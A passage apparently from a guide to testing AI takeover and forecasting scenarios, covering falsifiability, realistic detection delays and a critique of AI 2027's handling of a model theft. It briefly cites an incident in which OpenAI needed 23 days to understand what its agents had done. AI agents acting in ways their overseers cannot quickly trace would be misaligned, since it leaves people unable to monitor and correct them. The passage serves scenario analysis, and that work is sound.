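| No observation that would count against it | Ask what the writer would have to see, and by when, to abandon it |

The detection check needs realistic figures. OpenAI took 23 days from an early alert to understand what its agents had done in July 2026, so a scenario in which officials know everything on the first day needs a good explanation. The last check also catches scenarios whose writers postpone the date after every miss. If a writer says only that a jump will come "soon", no year without one can refute the scenario.

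AI 2027 does well on most of these tests because it branches, includes governments and makes many numerical predictions that can turn out wrong. It does less well on the theft, which the developer notices at once and which comes at a time that suits the argument against a pause. A planner who uses the scenario to argue that a long pause is impossible should rerun it without the theft.
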